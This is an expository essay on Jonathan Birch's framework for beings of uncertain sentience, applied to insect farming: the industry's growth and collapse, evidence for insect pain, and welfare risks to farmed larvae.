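# Insect sentience and insect farming in Jonathan Birch's "The Edge of Sentience"

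## Insect farming and Birch's framework for uncertain sentience

Insect farming is the raising of insects in captivity, mostly as feed for farmed animals and pets and to a lesser extent as food for people. Advocates promote it as a source of protein that needs little land and can use food waste as feed. It raises a question of animal welfare only if insects are sentient, meaning that they can have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain, and nobody knows whether they are. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed a way to decide how to treat beings whose sentience is uncertain, from crabs to patients with severe brain injuries, without waiting for scientists to settle the question. He concluded that adult insects may well be sentient, that larvae urgently need study, and that companies should need a licence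 to farm either.

### The animals and the industry

Insect farms mainly raise black soldier flies, mealworms (beetle larvae) and crickets. *Welfare Considerations for Farmed Black Soldier Flies (Hermetia illucens)*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes the usual method for the fly. Workers keep a few thousand larvae in each plastic pan, stack the pans to save space, and feed the larvae for 10 to 20 days on by-products such as spent brewers' grain. The larvae moult as they grow, passing through six stages called instars. The farm then kills nearly all of them for feed, except those it needs as breeding adults.

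Farms also kill mealworms as larvae. Crickets have no larval stage; they hatch as small wingless versions of the adult, and farms usually kill them at or close to adulthood. The life stage matters because scientists have done most of their experiments on adult insects. Lambert, Elwin and colleagues (2025), in *Chains of Commerce*, treat cricket farming, for both food and feed, as part of the commercial trade in wild animals.

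Estimates of how many insects are farmed are rough and date from 2020. Rethink Priorities estimates 200 to 300 billion black soldier flies a year, and the usual figure for crickets is 370 to 430 billion. By comparison, farms slaughter about 79 billion birds and land mammals a year for meat. Because larvae live so briefly, however, only 8 to 16 billion flies are alive on a given day, compared with about 31 billion birds and mammals.

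Birch quotes a forecast by Jeff Sebo and Jason Schukraft, both critics of the industry, that insect farming was "poised to grow 50 times larger in the next decade", which would require growth of about 48 per cent a year. People in the industry hoped for similar growth. Rethink Priorities cites a 2021 projection that demand for insect protein would rise from about 10,000 tonnes to as much as 500,000 tonnes by 2030, also a fiftyfold increase. Annual investment had already risen from $10–20 million in 2015 to more than $400 million in 2020.

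Insect producers then began to run short of money. The best-known of the new producers, the French company Ÿnsect, farmed mealworms on an industrial scale for animal feed, pet food and fertiliser (AgFunderNews, *Judicial liquidation for Ÿnsect as insect farming sector ‘struggles to become competitive’*). It had raised over €600 million by the time a French court ordered its liquidation in December 2025 (AgTechNavigator, *Ÿnsect’s collapse raises big questions*, 2025). In June 2026 the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT reported the bankruptcy of Divaks, which had planned a €67 million insect protein factory (*67 mln. eurų vertės vabzdžių baltymų gamyklą planavusi bendrovė „Divaks“ bankrutuoja*, 2026). In *Insect protein*, the trade journalist Bambridge-Sutton (2026) collected explanations from people who follow the sector: factories were expensive to build and run, investors paid for capacity before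 there were buyers, and disgust kept people from buying insect food a second time. Even in animal feed, insect meal struggled to compete with established proteins.

Some companies are still building, but on a smaller scale. In October 2026 the Finnish company Volare opened a €15 million plant, according to Tech.eu's *Volare opens €15M 10,000 m² insect protein factory* (2026). FoodBev Media's *Volare opens 5,000-tonne insect protein facility in Finland, raises €7.1m* describes it as the company's first at industrial scale. InsectBiotech raised €7.2 million in August to expand in Andalusia. Its co-founder thinks the setbacks have shown which approaches work, according to *‘Earlier failures do not invalidate model’* (Lim, 2026). The Dutch producer Protix sells black soldier fly meal, oil and purée. *How to make industrial insect farming more sustainable* (Hartley, 2026) describes pet food as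 a prime market and quotes a researcher who dates industrial production of the fly only to 2023.

Fiftyfold growth on the original schedule now looks very unlikely. Supplying 500,000 tonnes would take roughly a hundred plants of Volare's size. Birch doubted that people would eat many more insects but expected farms to sell more of them as feed, and that growth in feed has not yet happened on a large scale. This doesn't show that the number of farmed insects has fallen, since a sector can keep growing after losing its most famous company. But the slump does weaken the argument from urgency. Birch worried that new kinds of farming would spread before anyone had written rules for them, and governments now have more time to write them than the forecasts implied.

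### From a shared duty to a debate about precautions

Birch considers no theory of sentience secure enough to build on, and on the 80,000 Hours podcast gave none more than a 50 per cent chance of being correct. In the book, Birch instead marks out a range of theories that policy-makers should take seriously. At one end, sentience requires brain mechanisms that only primates have. At the other, the midbrain is enough, or any structure that does a similar job in another animal. In insects, that structure might be the central complex, a brain region that integrates information about the body and its surroundings and helps select actions. Birch excludes views outside this range, such as the view that only creatures with language are sentient or that a spinal cord is sentient on its own.

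Birch argues that people who disagree about these questions can still share a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity causing it cannot be defended on any serious ethical view, as with torturing an animal for fun. It is also gratuitous if the activity can be defended, as many people think farming can, but those responsible fail to take proportionate steps to limit the harm. Other writers have proposed a duty to reduce suffering as far as is reasonably possible. Birch replies that it is always reasonably possible to stop what one is doing, including driving, and that few people accept a duty that strong. He also concedes that principles like his weaker one leave room to defend low-welfare practices as necessary, and that animal rights theorists strongly object to such principles.

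Birch defines two categories for applying the duty where sentience is in doubt. A being is a *sentience candidate* if the evidence points to a realistic possibility of sentience that policy-makers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and to design and assess precautions. A being is an *investigation priority* if it is not yet a candidate but further study could plausibly make it one, and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions. Birch considers adult insects sentience candidates and insect larvae investigation priorities.

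The first definition requires positive evidence that sentience is possible, because everything would qualify if it were enough that nobody could rule sentience out. It also requires the evidence to be rich, because precautions can go wrong. Someone who knows almost nothing about what harms an animal can only guess at what would help it, and in that case Birch would rather fund research than act on a guess.

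Candidature obliges people only to consider precautions. A cook who boils crabs alive may doubt that crabs feel anything, but in Birch's view it is still negligent not to look into the evidence, and reckless to accept that the crab might suffer and then refuse to take proportionate steps. Candidature doesn't settle what those steps are. If scientists found good evidence of sentience in dust mites, people might reasonably conclude that there was nothing proportionate to be done for them. Birch deliberately sets a low threshold of evidence, which only makes sense if crossing it has mild consequences, such as starting a discussion. A threshold that low would be intolerable if crossing it led to bans. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Birch similarly said that advice to "err on the side of caution" could mean anything from a tiny gesture to a transformed way of life.

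### Citizens' panels and the four tests of proportionality

In Birch's framework, experts judge which beings are sentience candidates, and ordinary citizens judge which precautions are proportionate. Birch argues that weighing possible harm to animals against burdens on people is a choice between values, and that scientists have no special authority over values. His example is the closing of British schools in March 2020. When the government's epidemiological advisers recommended it, they made a trade-off between children's interests and hospital capacity that no democratic body had examined.

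Birch instead proposes a panel of about 150 people, chosen by stratified random sampling to resemble the population. Officials would publish a shortlist of options beforehand, and outside groups could force them to add others. Over several days, scientists, lawyers and ethicists would answer the panel's questions, and the panel would then deliberate and vote. Elected politicians would keep the power to adopt, amend or reject the result. Birch prefers this to a referendum because the evidence keeps changing and a country cannot easily vote repeatedly on the same complicated question.

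Birch leaves it to experts to decide which animals count as sentience candidates, though he admits that this is partly a value judgement, since someone has to decide what would be irresponsible to ignore. The experts therefore control which animals the public gets to discuss.

The panel would apply four tests to each option in order. The first, permissibility in principle, rules out any option that violates absolute human rights or departs too far from the members' shared values. An option passes the second, adequacy, if it reduces the risk to a level the panel finds acceptable or, where no option can do that, if it achieves the largest reduction available. It passes the third, reasonable necessity, if it imposes no burden or harm beyond what adequacy requires. For the fourth, consistency, the option must fit how society handles comparable risks, or the panel must be able to justify the difference.

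Birch uses these tests to answer the worry that, if insects matter, people must give up driving, which kills insects in large numbers, and spraying pesticides, which is meant to kill them. He thinks this does not follow, because a democratic panel would be unlikely to find a ban on either reasonably necessary. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, by contrast, once treated it as beyond question that invertebrates make no direct moral claims on anyone, and took the absurdity of the opposite view as a reason to doubt that people have direct moral obligations even to apes.

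A ban on driving would certainly save insects. But people already accept some risk of death and injury to themselves and others in order to travel, so a panel would probably accept some risk to insects too. A ban would then be far more burdensome than an adequate response needs to be. Pesticide regulation offers a precedent, though it concerned the survival of bee colonies and not suffering. In 2018 the European Union banned three neonicotinoid pesticides with credible links to colony collapse. It did not ban the whole class, or all synthetic pesticides, because policy-makers thought that would be excessive for the threat they had identified.

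The answer depends heavily on what a panel would accept. Suppose the members found the current number of insects killed on the roads unacceptable, and no milder measure could reduce it enough. The adequacy test would then favour whichever permissible option reduced it most, which could be a ban. The four tests don't rule this out. Birch's reassurance is a prediction about how ordinary people would vote, which fits his stated aim of offering a procedure rather than a rule that generates verdicts. His proposals for insect farms have the same status.

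### The eight criteria and the UK's Sentience Act

Experts have to judge the evidence before a panel can meet, and most of the evidence about animals concerns pain. Pain is hard to distinguish from nociception, the nervous system's detection of damaging stimuli, which can occur without felt pain. A person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away by reflex and feels the pain only after the hand has begun to move. A similar withdrawal in a crab or a fly therefore shows very little about whether the animal feels anything.

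Birch and four colleagues had to deal with this problem in a 2021 review for the UK government. On leaving the European Union, the UK had dropped a treaty clause that recognised animals as sentient, and ministers promised a law to replace it. The first draft covered only vertebrates. Under pressure from campaigners, the environment department commissioned Birch's team to examine cephalopod molluscs (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and decapod crustaceans (crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps). The team reworked a list of indicators from 1991 into eight criteria:

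1. Nociception: the animal has receptors that respond to damaging stimuli.
2. Sensory integration: its brain has regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Integrated nociception: nerve pathways connect the receptors to those regions.
4. Analgesia: painkillers or similar drugs, or the animal's own neurotransmitters, alter its response to harm as they would if they affected pain.
5. Motivational trade-offs: it weighs avoiding harm against gaining a reward.
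6. Flexible self-protection: it tends, guards or rubs the injured part of its body.
7. Associative learning: it learns about harm in ways that go beyond the simplest conditioning.
8. Analgesia preference: when injured, it seeks out painkillers or anaesthetics.

Neither the presence nor the absence of any one item on the list settles whether an animal is sentient. Birch compares the criteria to symptoms of a disease, each of which makes the diagnosis more likely. The team excluded the simplest forms of conditioning because a rat's spinal cord is capable of them even after it has been surgically disconnected from the brain. The list fits best with theories that link sentience to the central integration of information for learning and decision-making, and someone who gave those theories no credence would have little reason to be persuaded by it.

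An experiment on pygmy octopuses by the biologist Robyn Crook illustrates the kind of evidence that counts towards sentience. Crook injected acetic acid into one arm of each animal. The octopuses scraped at the injected skin and afterwards avoided the chamber where they had felt the acid's effects. They came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic, which also stopped the scraping and the heightened activity in the nerves between arm and brain. A reflex would explain the scraping but not the change in chamber preference. The groups were small, with seven or eight octopuses in each.

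The team reviewed more than 300 studies and found the strongest evidence of sentience in octopuses. It found little for penaeid shrimps, the group that includes the most commercially important farmed species. However, the government needed a single rule on which animals to protect. The team advised it to include all cephalopods and all decapods, partly because a law that covered only some suborders of decapods would confuse the officials applying it. Ministers took the advice and included both groups in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which obliges the government to consider animal welfare when it makes policy.

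The commission did not cover insects, so their absence from the Act does not reflect a finding against them. The result is odd under Birch's framework, because the Act covers penaeid shrimps, which he regards as only an investigation priority, but leaves out adult insects, which he regards as sentience candidates. Treating decapods and insects differently is even harder to defend given their biology. Both have a brain centre for learning and memory, and the neuroscientist Nicholas Strausfeld and colleagues have argued that the two centres share an evolutionary origin. Birch concludes that the case for sentience in crabs cannot be separated from the case for insects.

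## Whether adult insects may be sentient: Birch's case and the doubts

Entomologists traditionally assumed that insects feel no pain, because insects often carry on as normal after severe injuries. In 1984 Craig Eisemann and colleagues collected examples. A locust kept feeding while a mantis ate it. A half-dissected tsetse fly flew in to feed. Male mantises went on mating while their partners ate them, and an insect with a crushed foot pressed it to the ground with as much force as before. The group knew of no insect that limped or protected a wound. They also thought that insects lacked nociceptors, the sensory cells that detect damage, and that their brains were too small and simple for pain.

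Birch finds these observations striking but doesn't think they rule out sentience. Clusters of nerve cells in an insect's thorax and abdomen might control its reactions to wounds there, while its brain separately weighs up risks and rewards. Such an insect could be indifferent to a torn abdomen and still suffer from heat. The older entomologists didn't rule out sentience either. V. B. Wigglesworth, who in 1980 described how calmly a caterpillar responds to being nipped with forceps, was sure that some stimuli, most clearly high temperature, could cause insects pain. Eisemann's group advised experimenters to inactivate an insect's nervous system before injuring it, as a precaution.

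The insect biologist Meghan Barrett and the philosopher Bob Fischer later answered the 1984 paper claim by claim, in a reply that Rowe sets out in *Research Summary*. Scientists have since found nociceptors in several insect species. The injury reports were anecdotes, and nobody had measured how often such behaviour occurs. For instance, female mantises eat their mates in only a minority of wild matings. Injured people also carry on in a crisis, and injured prey animals hide a limp from predators. Barrett and Fischer concede that insects don't respond to wounds as mammals do, and argue only that the question is open.

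### Four lines of evidence

Birch's positive case has four parts, and each needs an assumption to get from what insects do to what they feel.

One part of Birch's case uses the eight criteria for pain. He gives little weight to nociceptors alone and more to an experiment in which Matilda Gibbons and colleagues offered bumblebees sugar solutions of different strengths at heat pads of different temperatures. The bees accepted more heat for sweeter sugar. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (2023), add that the bees chose in much the same way when the researchers took away the heat and sugar and left only the cues the bees had learned to associate with them. The bees must therefore have relied on memory, so a simple reflex to heat cannot explain their choices. Crump and colleagues infer that bees compare good and bad options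 in a common mental currency. In people, feelings of pleasure and pain plausibly serve as that currency, and a premise of the argument is that they might in bees too.

Another part concerns mood. In a judgement bias test, researchers train an animal to expect a reward after one cue, such as green, and a punishment after another, such as blue, and then show it a cue in between. The animal has an optimistic bias if it is more willing than usual to act as if a reward is coming, and a pessimistic bias if it is less willing. When Melissa Bateson and colleagues shook honeybees in 2011 to imitate an attack on the hive, the bees became more pessimistic about ambiguous smells. Researchers have repeatedly found such biases in bees and fruit flies, and they often treat similar biases in mammals and birds as signs of felt mood. But Elizabeth Paul and colleagues think that finding judgement bias in invertebrates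 raises the question of whether it involves conscious feeling in any animal.

The neuroscientist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein base their case for insect sentience on anatomy. They start with Björn Merker's theory that in vertebrates the midbrain and some connected structures are enough for feeling. These structures model the animal's moving body, its surroundings and its most pressing needs, which helps it choose what to do next. Barron and Klein argue that the insect brain's central complex does the same job. Their conclusion follows only if sentience depends on the general type of computation a brain performs, not on the exact algorithm or the way neurons carry it out. Birch finds this assumption reasonable but expects many people to reject it.

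The remaining evidence concerns memory and learning. Honeybees searching a maze with many arms avoid the arms they have already visited. In another test, a bee has to remember a colour it saw at the entrance so that it can choose the right branch further on. Fruit flies can learn that one event predicts another after a gap in time, which is called trace conditioning. Dhruv Grover and colleagues showed this with visual cues in 2022, and found that a distraction during the gap disrupted the learning, as it would if the flies had to keep the cue in mind.

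Some evidence suggests that people need to be aware of the cue to learn across a time gap. Birch's argument assumes that abilities linked to conscious experience in people may also be linked to it in insects. However, the human task requires people to learn to blink at exactly the right moment to block a puff of air, and the insect tests leave out this demanding part. The link between such abilities and experience is also loose in people, who can hold a string of symbols in memory for several seconds without consciously experiencing it the whole time.

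The four parts overlap. The heat trade-off, judgement bias and the central complex all support the idea that an insect's brain evaluates its options centrally. Anyone who thinks a brain can do that without feeling anything can discount all three at once. Birch concludes only that the evidence as a whole makes sentience more likely than people had thought, and that it is enough to make bees and fruit flies sentience candidates.

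### From bees and fruit flies to all adult insects

Birch's case that all adult insects may be sentient relies on the central complex, which they all have and which has changed very little over 500 million years of evolution. He does not generalise from advanced memory and learning in bees, because scientists have never tested the great majority of the roughly one million known insect species for either. The central complex is not fully developed in larvae, so the argument does not extend to them.

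Birch also considers it a double standard to generalise from a few species of fish but not from a few species of insect. He counts all adult fishes as sentience candidates, including sharks and lampreys, although researchers have linked their shared midbrain mechanisms to sentience in only a few species.

Birch calls this a delicate judgement call. There are about 45,000 vertebrate species, so adding insects multiplies the number of candidate species by at least twenty and possibly by more than a hundred. Someone who finds that unacceptable could stay consistent by classing sharks, lampreys and every insect except bees and fruit flies as investigation priorities rather than candidates. Birch accepts that another panel of experts might decide this. He would therefore give investigation priorities some provisional protection too, so that less depends on which category an animal falls into.

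Generalising from bees and fruit flies to all insects matters a great deal for farming, because the main farmed species are neither. Birch's case that adult crickets, black soldier flies and mealworm beetles may be sentient depends mostly on the central complex, and so on an assumption about computation that many people doubt. Direct evidence on the farmed species would make the case less dependent on that assumption.

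### How insects score, and what they do when burned

Birch had already helped to score insects against the eight criteria in *Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed six orders, the large groups into which biologists divide insects. He and his colleagues counted a criterion only if they had high or very high confidence that an order met it. They called three or four criteria "substantial evidence" of pain and five or more "strong evidence".

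| Order | Adults | Juveniles |
|---|---|---|
| Flies and mosquitoes (including black soldier flies) | 6 | 3–4 |
| Cockroaches and termites | 6 | 3–4 |
| Bees, wasps and ants | 4 | fewer than 3 |
| Butterflies and moths | 3–4 | 3–4, in the last instar only |
| Crickets, grasshoppers and locusts | 3–4 | fewer than 3 |
| Beetles (including mealworms) | fewer than 3 | fewer than 3 |

The scores largely reflect how much scientists have studied each group. Beetles score lowest, and scientists have barely studied them for signs of pain. The team found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion. Barrett, Chittka and colleagues (2022) explain in *Short research summary* that a low score suggests a group is unlikely to feel pain only if good studies have shown that it lacks the indicators. Otherwise, whether it feels pain is unknown.

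That is a fair rule, but it takes a very good experiment to show that an insect fails a criterion. In one study, injured honeybees drank no more morphine than uninjured ones. Crump and colleagues do not count this as a failure, because insects lack the receptors that detect morphine, and because the bees had morphine and ordinary feeders at the same time and may not have connected the drug with its later effects. Both points are reasonable, but researchers have no positive evidence on this criterion either. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, a 2023 review, found nothing to suggest that any insect or crustacean prefers painkillers when injured.

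*Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of Eisemann's claim that insects do not protect their injuries. The researchers touched one antenna on each of 30 bumblebees with a probe at 65°C, did the same to 28 others with an unheated probe, and left 24 untouched. Over the next two minutes, bees touched with the hot probe groomed that antenna for an average of 6.7 seconds and the other for 0.8 seconds. Bees touched with the unheated probe groomed the touched antenna for 1.2 seconds. The effect of heat was brief, and over the full 25 minutes bees groomed a touched antenna more than the other one whether or not the probe was hot. Because of this experiment, Gibbons and colleagues raised the score for adult bees, wasps and ants from four criteria to five.

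In *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, Manzi and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled version on a farmed species. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?* describes the procedure. The team bought 80 adult house crickets, half of them male, from a pet supplier. Each cricket went through three conditions in random order: a soldering iron at 65°C held to one antenna for five seconds, the same contact with an unheated iron, and handling without contact with an iron. The researchers filmed each cricket for ten minutes, and observers scored the films without knowing which condition they were watching.

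The researchers report in Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year* that after the hot iron, the crickets were more than twice as likely to groom the affected antenna as in the control condition, and groomed it for about four times as long. After gentle touch or no contact, they groomed both antennae about equally, so general agitation is a poor explanation. Males and females responded alike, in both calmer and more stressful surroundings. Taylor (2025) also found longer grooming after heat in a second cricket species.

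The cricket study is also useful because it comes from a different group, which includes researchers at the University of Sydney. Much of the other evidence comes from a small network of collaborators. Birch co-wrote both the eight criteria and the 2022 review that applied them to insects, and several of the bumblebee researchers have ties to a research project he leads. These connections make independent replication more valuable, though they don't make the results wrong.

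There is evidence of longer-lasting effects in ants. In *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) report that 43 per cent of black garden ants limped 20 minutes after having a foot burned, compared with 3 per cent of ants that were only anaesthetised and handled. Some of the limping may have occurred simply because the burned foot no longer worked properly. The researchers also amputated a foot from other ants and, four days later, put them on a plate that slowly grew hotter. These ants sped up at 36°C, while uninjured ants sped up at 38°C. In mammals, lasting sensitivity to mild heat after an injury is a sign of chronic pain. Burned ants gave mixed results, and they sped up only at 40°C.

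### Small brains, missing circuits and worms

The biologist Shelley Adamo doubts that any of this behaviour requires feeling. In *Do insects feel pain?* (2016), Adamo found no known neural or behavioural sign of the emotional side of pain in insects, and noted that robots show more human-like pain behaviour than insects do. Since those robots presumably feel nothing, such behaviour alone is weak evidence of pain. Adamo has also argued from evolution. Neurons use a lot of energy, insects are under strong pressure to keep their brains small, and the emotional side of pain in mammals depends on large, heavily connected networks. If an insect can avoid harm with a circuit that registers damage and changes its behaviour, natural selection is unlikely to favour one that uses more energy to add feeling.

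Barrett and Fischer reply that brain size is a poor guide to sentience. The largest insect brain measured, from a wasp called the tarantula hawk, weighs about as much as the smallest known vertebrate brain, from a gecko, and has the same number of neurons, about 1.8 million. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, and nobody concludes that they are much more likely to feel pain. The wasp is an extreme case, however, and most insects have far smaller brains. A better reply to the argument that feeling would take too many resources is that it assumes feeling needs extra circuitry. Barron and Klein think feeling comes with the model of its body and surroundings that an insect needs anyway to act, though nobody knows whether they are right.

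In 2021, the neuroscientist Brian Key and two colleagues argued that a brain can feel a stimulus only if it monitors and predicts its own processing of that stimulus, which requires several layers of circuits connected in a particular way. They did not find those connections in the pathways that process signals of damage in the fruit fly's brain, and concluded that fruit flies and other insects with similar brains cannot feel pain.

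Key's argument usefully specifies what wiring to look for, but it depends on a theory that many researchers don't share. On Merker's theory, for example, a brain can have feelings without monitoring its own processing. Birch means his framework for disputes like this, in which neither side's theory is secure enough to settle how people should treat insects.

Another objection is that the criteria are too easy to meet. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argued in 2020 that the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, meets many of them. The worm will cross a dry, potentially harmful surface to reach an attractive smell, but only if it is hungry enough. This looks like a trade-off between harm and reward.

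Birch replies that the worm probably isn't weighing anything. Researchers have traced the behaviour to the worm's neural wiring, and hunger seems to dampen threat detection through a single connection between two neurons. Bees, by contrast, choose between heat pads in advance, from memory. The reply is convincing about the worm, but it means that reviewers must judge how an animal makes trade-offs as well as whether it makes them. Scientists know much less about how bees decide, so they could still discover a simpler mechanism than the behaviour suggests. Birch lists nematodes as investigation priorities and does not treat the idea of a sentient worm as absurd.

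Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, address a broader form of the objection, that some people and animals almost everyone considers unconscious also meet some of the criteria. Unconscious people meet all four of the neural criteria. Rats protect their injuries even after surgeons have disconnected the higher parts of their brains, and cats in the same condition can still learn simple associations. Fischer and colleagues answer that a test used to identify animals that may deserve precautions has to allow some false positives, unlike a proof of sentience.

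That answer defends the framework, but the examples still weaken some of the evidence. If a rat can tend a wound without its higher brain, a cricket's grooming is weak evidence that it feels pain. Memory-based trade-offs and the more demanding kinds of learning are better evidence, and most of that comes from bees and fruit flies.

Fischer and colleagues also defend the threshold of five criteria by pointing to the United States' decision in 1970 to extend its Animal Welfare Act to birds. By their count, adult birds would have met only three of the eight criteria with high confidence, based on the research available in 1969. Insects would now meet seven if reviewers pooled the evidence for the whole class, as Fischer and colleagues did for birds. They argue that anyone who approves of the decision about birds can hardly call five criteria too low a threshold.

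The precedent is weaker than it looks. Legislators in 1970 were not counting criteria, and they could reasonably have given weight to the similarities between birds and mammals. The law also excluded birds used in farming and research, which makes it an awkward model for protecting insects on farms. The comparison does show that governments have protected animals before scientists had good evidence that they feel pain.

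### The New York Declaration

The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which includes a cautious statement about insects, was launched at New York University in April 2024. It grew out of conversations between Birch and two other philosophers, Kristin Andrews and Jeff Sebo. About 40 researchers signed it at first, including the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Christof Koch and the philosopher David Chalmers, and hundreds more have signed since.

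The signatories hold that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. They add that it is irresponsible to ignore such a possibility when making decisions that affect an animal. This closely follows Birch's definition of a sentience candidate.

Critics called the declaration premature because scientists disagree about what consciousness is and how to detect it in an animal that cannot describe its experience. But the signatories claimed only a realistic possibility that insects are conscious, which is compatible with deep disagreement about theory. Waiting for agreement would mean deciding how to treat insects without considering the risk that they are conscious. Some bioethicists object for the opposite reason. They would presume consciousness wherever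 it is possible, and they reasonably worry that a call for more research will lead to more captivity and more painful experiments, like those that burned crickets and ants.

The charge of prematurity is stronger against the final statement, which is about ethics. Birch would leave value judgements to citizens, but a list of eminent signatories can make a value judgement look like a scientific finding. The declaration is also less precise than the book, because it refers to insects in general, whereas Birch counts only adults as sentience candidates.

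## Farmed larvae: evidence of sentience, welfare risks and killing methods

Farms kill nearly all black soldier flies and mealworms as larvae, so the case for sentience in adult insects leaves out most of the animals on these farms. Birch ranks larvae as investigation priorities, one step below adults, mainly because their central complex is immature. In the fruit fly, it is just visible in the third and final larval instar and develops much further during metamorphosis. Birch thinks this reveals little about other species because the number of instars varies so much. A mealworm can have between nine and 24.

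The ranking depends heavily on one brain region, the central complex. Fly larvae and adult crickets scored the same on the eight criteria for pain in the 2022 review, so anyone who doubts that the central complex has much to do with feeling has little reason to rank the crickets higher.

Birch is more confident about comparisons between life stages. He thinks an adult is more likely to be sentient than a larva, and a late instar more likely than an early one. Beyond that, he finds too little evidence to design precautions around, and he wants the companies that farm larvae to support the research. He warns against "the deliberate cultivation of pockets of ignorance". A company that suspects its animals can suffer may prefer not to find out, and it would have an incentive to avoid research if the rules protected only well-studied animals.

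### Why killing larvae younger may not help

Killing larvae as young as possible might not reduce harm, even if early instars are less likely to be sentient. Birch points out that young larvae are small, so a farm would have to raise and kill more of them to produce the same amount of protein.

Killing larvae younger means killing more of them per tonne, as some made-up figures illustrate. A tonne contains 5 million larvae if each weighs 0.2 g, and 20 million if each weighs 0.05 g. The expected number of sentient animals killed is the number killed multiplied by the chance that each is sentient. If that chance were 20 per cent for the older larvae, the expected number would be 1 million. Killing larvae at the younger age would lower the expected number only if their chance of being sentient were below 5 per cent. Nobody knows whether younger larvae are less than a quarter as likely to be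 sentient as older ones, which is what these weights require whatever the starting figure.

This sum counts only the larvae's deaths. Younger larvae also spend less time on the farm, which favours killing them early if most of the suffering comes from living there. But the farm would then need about four times as many breeding adults, which are the animals most likely to be sentient. A female black soldier fly typically lays a single clutch of 600 to 700 eggs (Barrett, Chia and colleagues, 2023, *Welfare considerations for farming black soldier flies*). At one Indonesian facility, 70 per cent of eggs hatched. On those figures, and ignoring larvae that die before slaughter, the tonne of older larvae needs about 11,000 mothers and the tonne of younger ones about 44,000.

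Farming larger larvae would also reduce the number killed per tonne. Researchers have disabled a gene that helps to start metamorphosis in black soldier flies, and the edited larvae grew two to three times as heavy, which would cut that number by at least half. But the edited larvae also spent about 20 times as long in the last instar, the stage at which Birch thinks larvae are most likely to be sentient, and Barrett and colleagues worry that such growth could damage their health.

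### Responses to heat and brain-cell counts

Most of what scientists know about how larvae respond to harm comes from fruit flies. *Standardized Protocols for Global and Local Thermal Nociception in Black Soldier Fly* (2026) adapted two fruit fly tests to the main farmed species. One test heats the whole larva, much as boiling does, and the other touches it with a hot probe. In the first test, black soldier fly larvae in the last instar began to thrash at 39.7°C, compared with 26.6°C for fruit fly larvae. In the second, they responded more often as the probe's temperature rose, and over 95 per cent responded above 66°C.

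These results are good evidence of nociception in a farmed larva but weak evidence of feeling, since a reflex could produce the thrashing. Trade-off tests like those on bumblebees would provide better evidence. The whole-body test also worked on first-instar larvae, so a reaction to heat does little to show when in development feeling might begin.

Meghan Barrett and three other researchers had earlier counted the cells in black soldier fly brains. They found about 2,300 in the first instar, 13,000 in the fourth, 20,000 in the sixth and 331,000 in adults. Most of the adult's cells are in the optic lobes, which process vision. The rest of the adult brain has about 42,000, only twice as many as the whole brain of a last-instar larva, so the jump at metamorphosis gives less reason to draw a sharp line between larvae and adults than it seems to. But this comparison may make the larval brain look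 closer to the adult's than it is, because some larval cells are precursors that will later divide to build the adult brain.

The steady growth in brain cell numbers fits Birch's claim that later instars are more likely to be sentient, but no particular number marks the point where feeling starts. Birch advises against using brain size as a marker of sentience. Adult fruit flies, which he counts as sentience candidates, have fewer brain cells than adult black soldier flies.

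### What can go wrong on a farm

Larvae give off heat as they feed. Barrett and colleagues cite unpublished measurements in which a plastic bin of feeding larvae reached 42°C in a room at 25 to 28°C. That is above the temperature at which last-instar larvae began to thrash in the 2026 experiment, and prolonged exposure to it kills them all. Farms can reduce the risk by putting fewer larvae in each bin, using wider and shallower bins, or spraying the feed with cool water.

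Crowding makes overheating more likely and helps disease spread. A common density is about four larvae per square centimetre, but Barrett and colleagues recommend one or two. They also think cannibalism may be more common in crowded, hungry larvae than producers report. In 2015 a group of 20 producers reported no large outbreaks of disease, but other accounts from the industry describe viruses that kill over 90 per cent of larvae. At a facility in Ghana, parasitic wasps killed an average of 52 per cent of the pupae in a batch.

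Larvae can eat almost anything, but their survival depends on the feed. In one study, only 35 per cent survived on pure chicken manure, while nearly all did once researchers added 20 per cent dried food waste. On human faeces, survival fell as low as 8 per cent under some feeding schedules. In one experiment with chicken feed, every larva died when the feed was 85 per cent water, and 19 per cent died when it was 75 per cent water. These results complicate the environmental case for insect farming, because the wastes that companies most want to get rid of can be among the worst feeds.

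Some farms also starve larvae for a day or two before killing them, to empty their guts. That is too short to work well, since it took 84 hours for 99 per cent of larvae to empty their guts. Fasting also did not reduce the number of microbes in the larvae. Barrett and colleagues recommend ending the practice.

Farms usually give breeding adults water but no food, because black soldier flies can reproduce without eating. The adults do eat when food is available. In one experiment, unmated flies lived 48 to 73 days on sugar water and 21 to 22 days on plain water. Some researchers have recommended withholding food to make females lay sooner. Barrett and colleagues regard this as starvation and want farms to feed every adult. Breeding adults are a small minority of the animals on a farm, but Birch's framework already calls for discussing precautions for them, and feeding them is a precaution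 that is simple to describe and test.

### Assessing the welfare of an insect

Much of this advice relies on death rates. In *Animal Welfare Cases*, Browning and Veit (2025) imagine the manager of a black soldier fly farm who wants to know how well the animals are doing but has no validated indicator, meaning one that researchers have confirmed tracks this species' welfare. Death rates reflect only the worst conditions, and farms can undercount deaths because larvae eat the bodies. But insects die quickly in bad conditions, so death rates may be more informative for them than for cattle.

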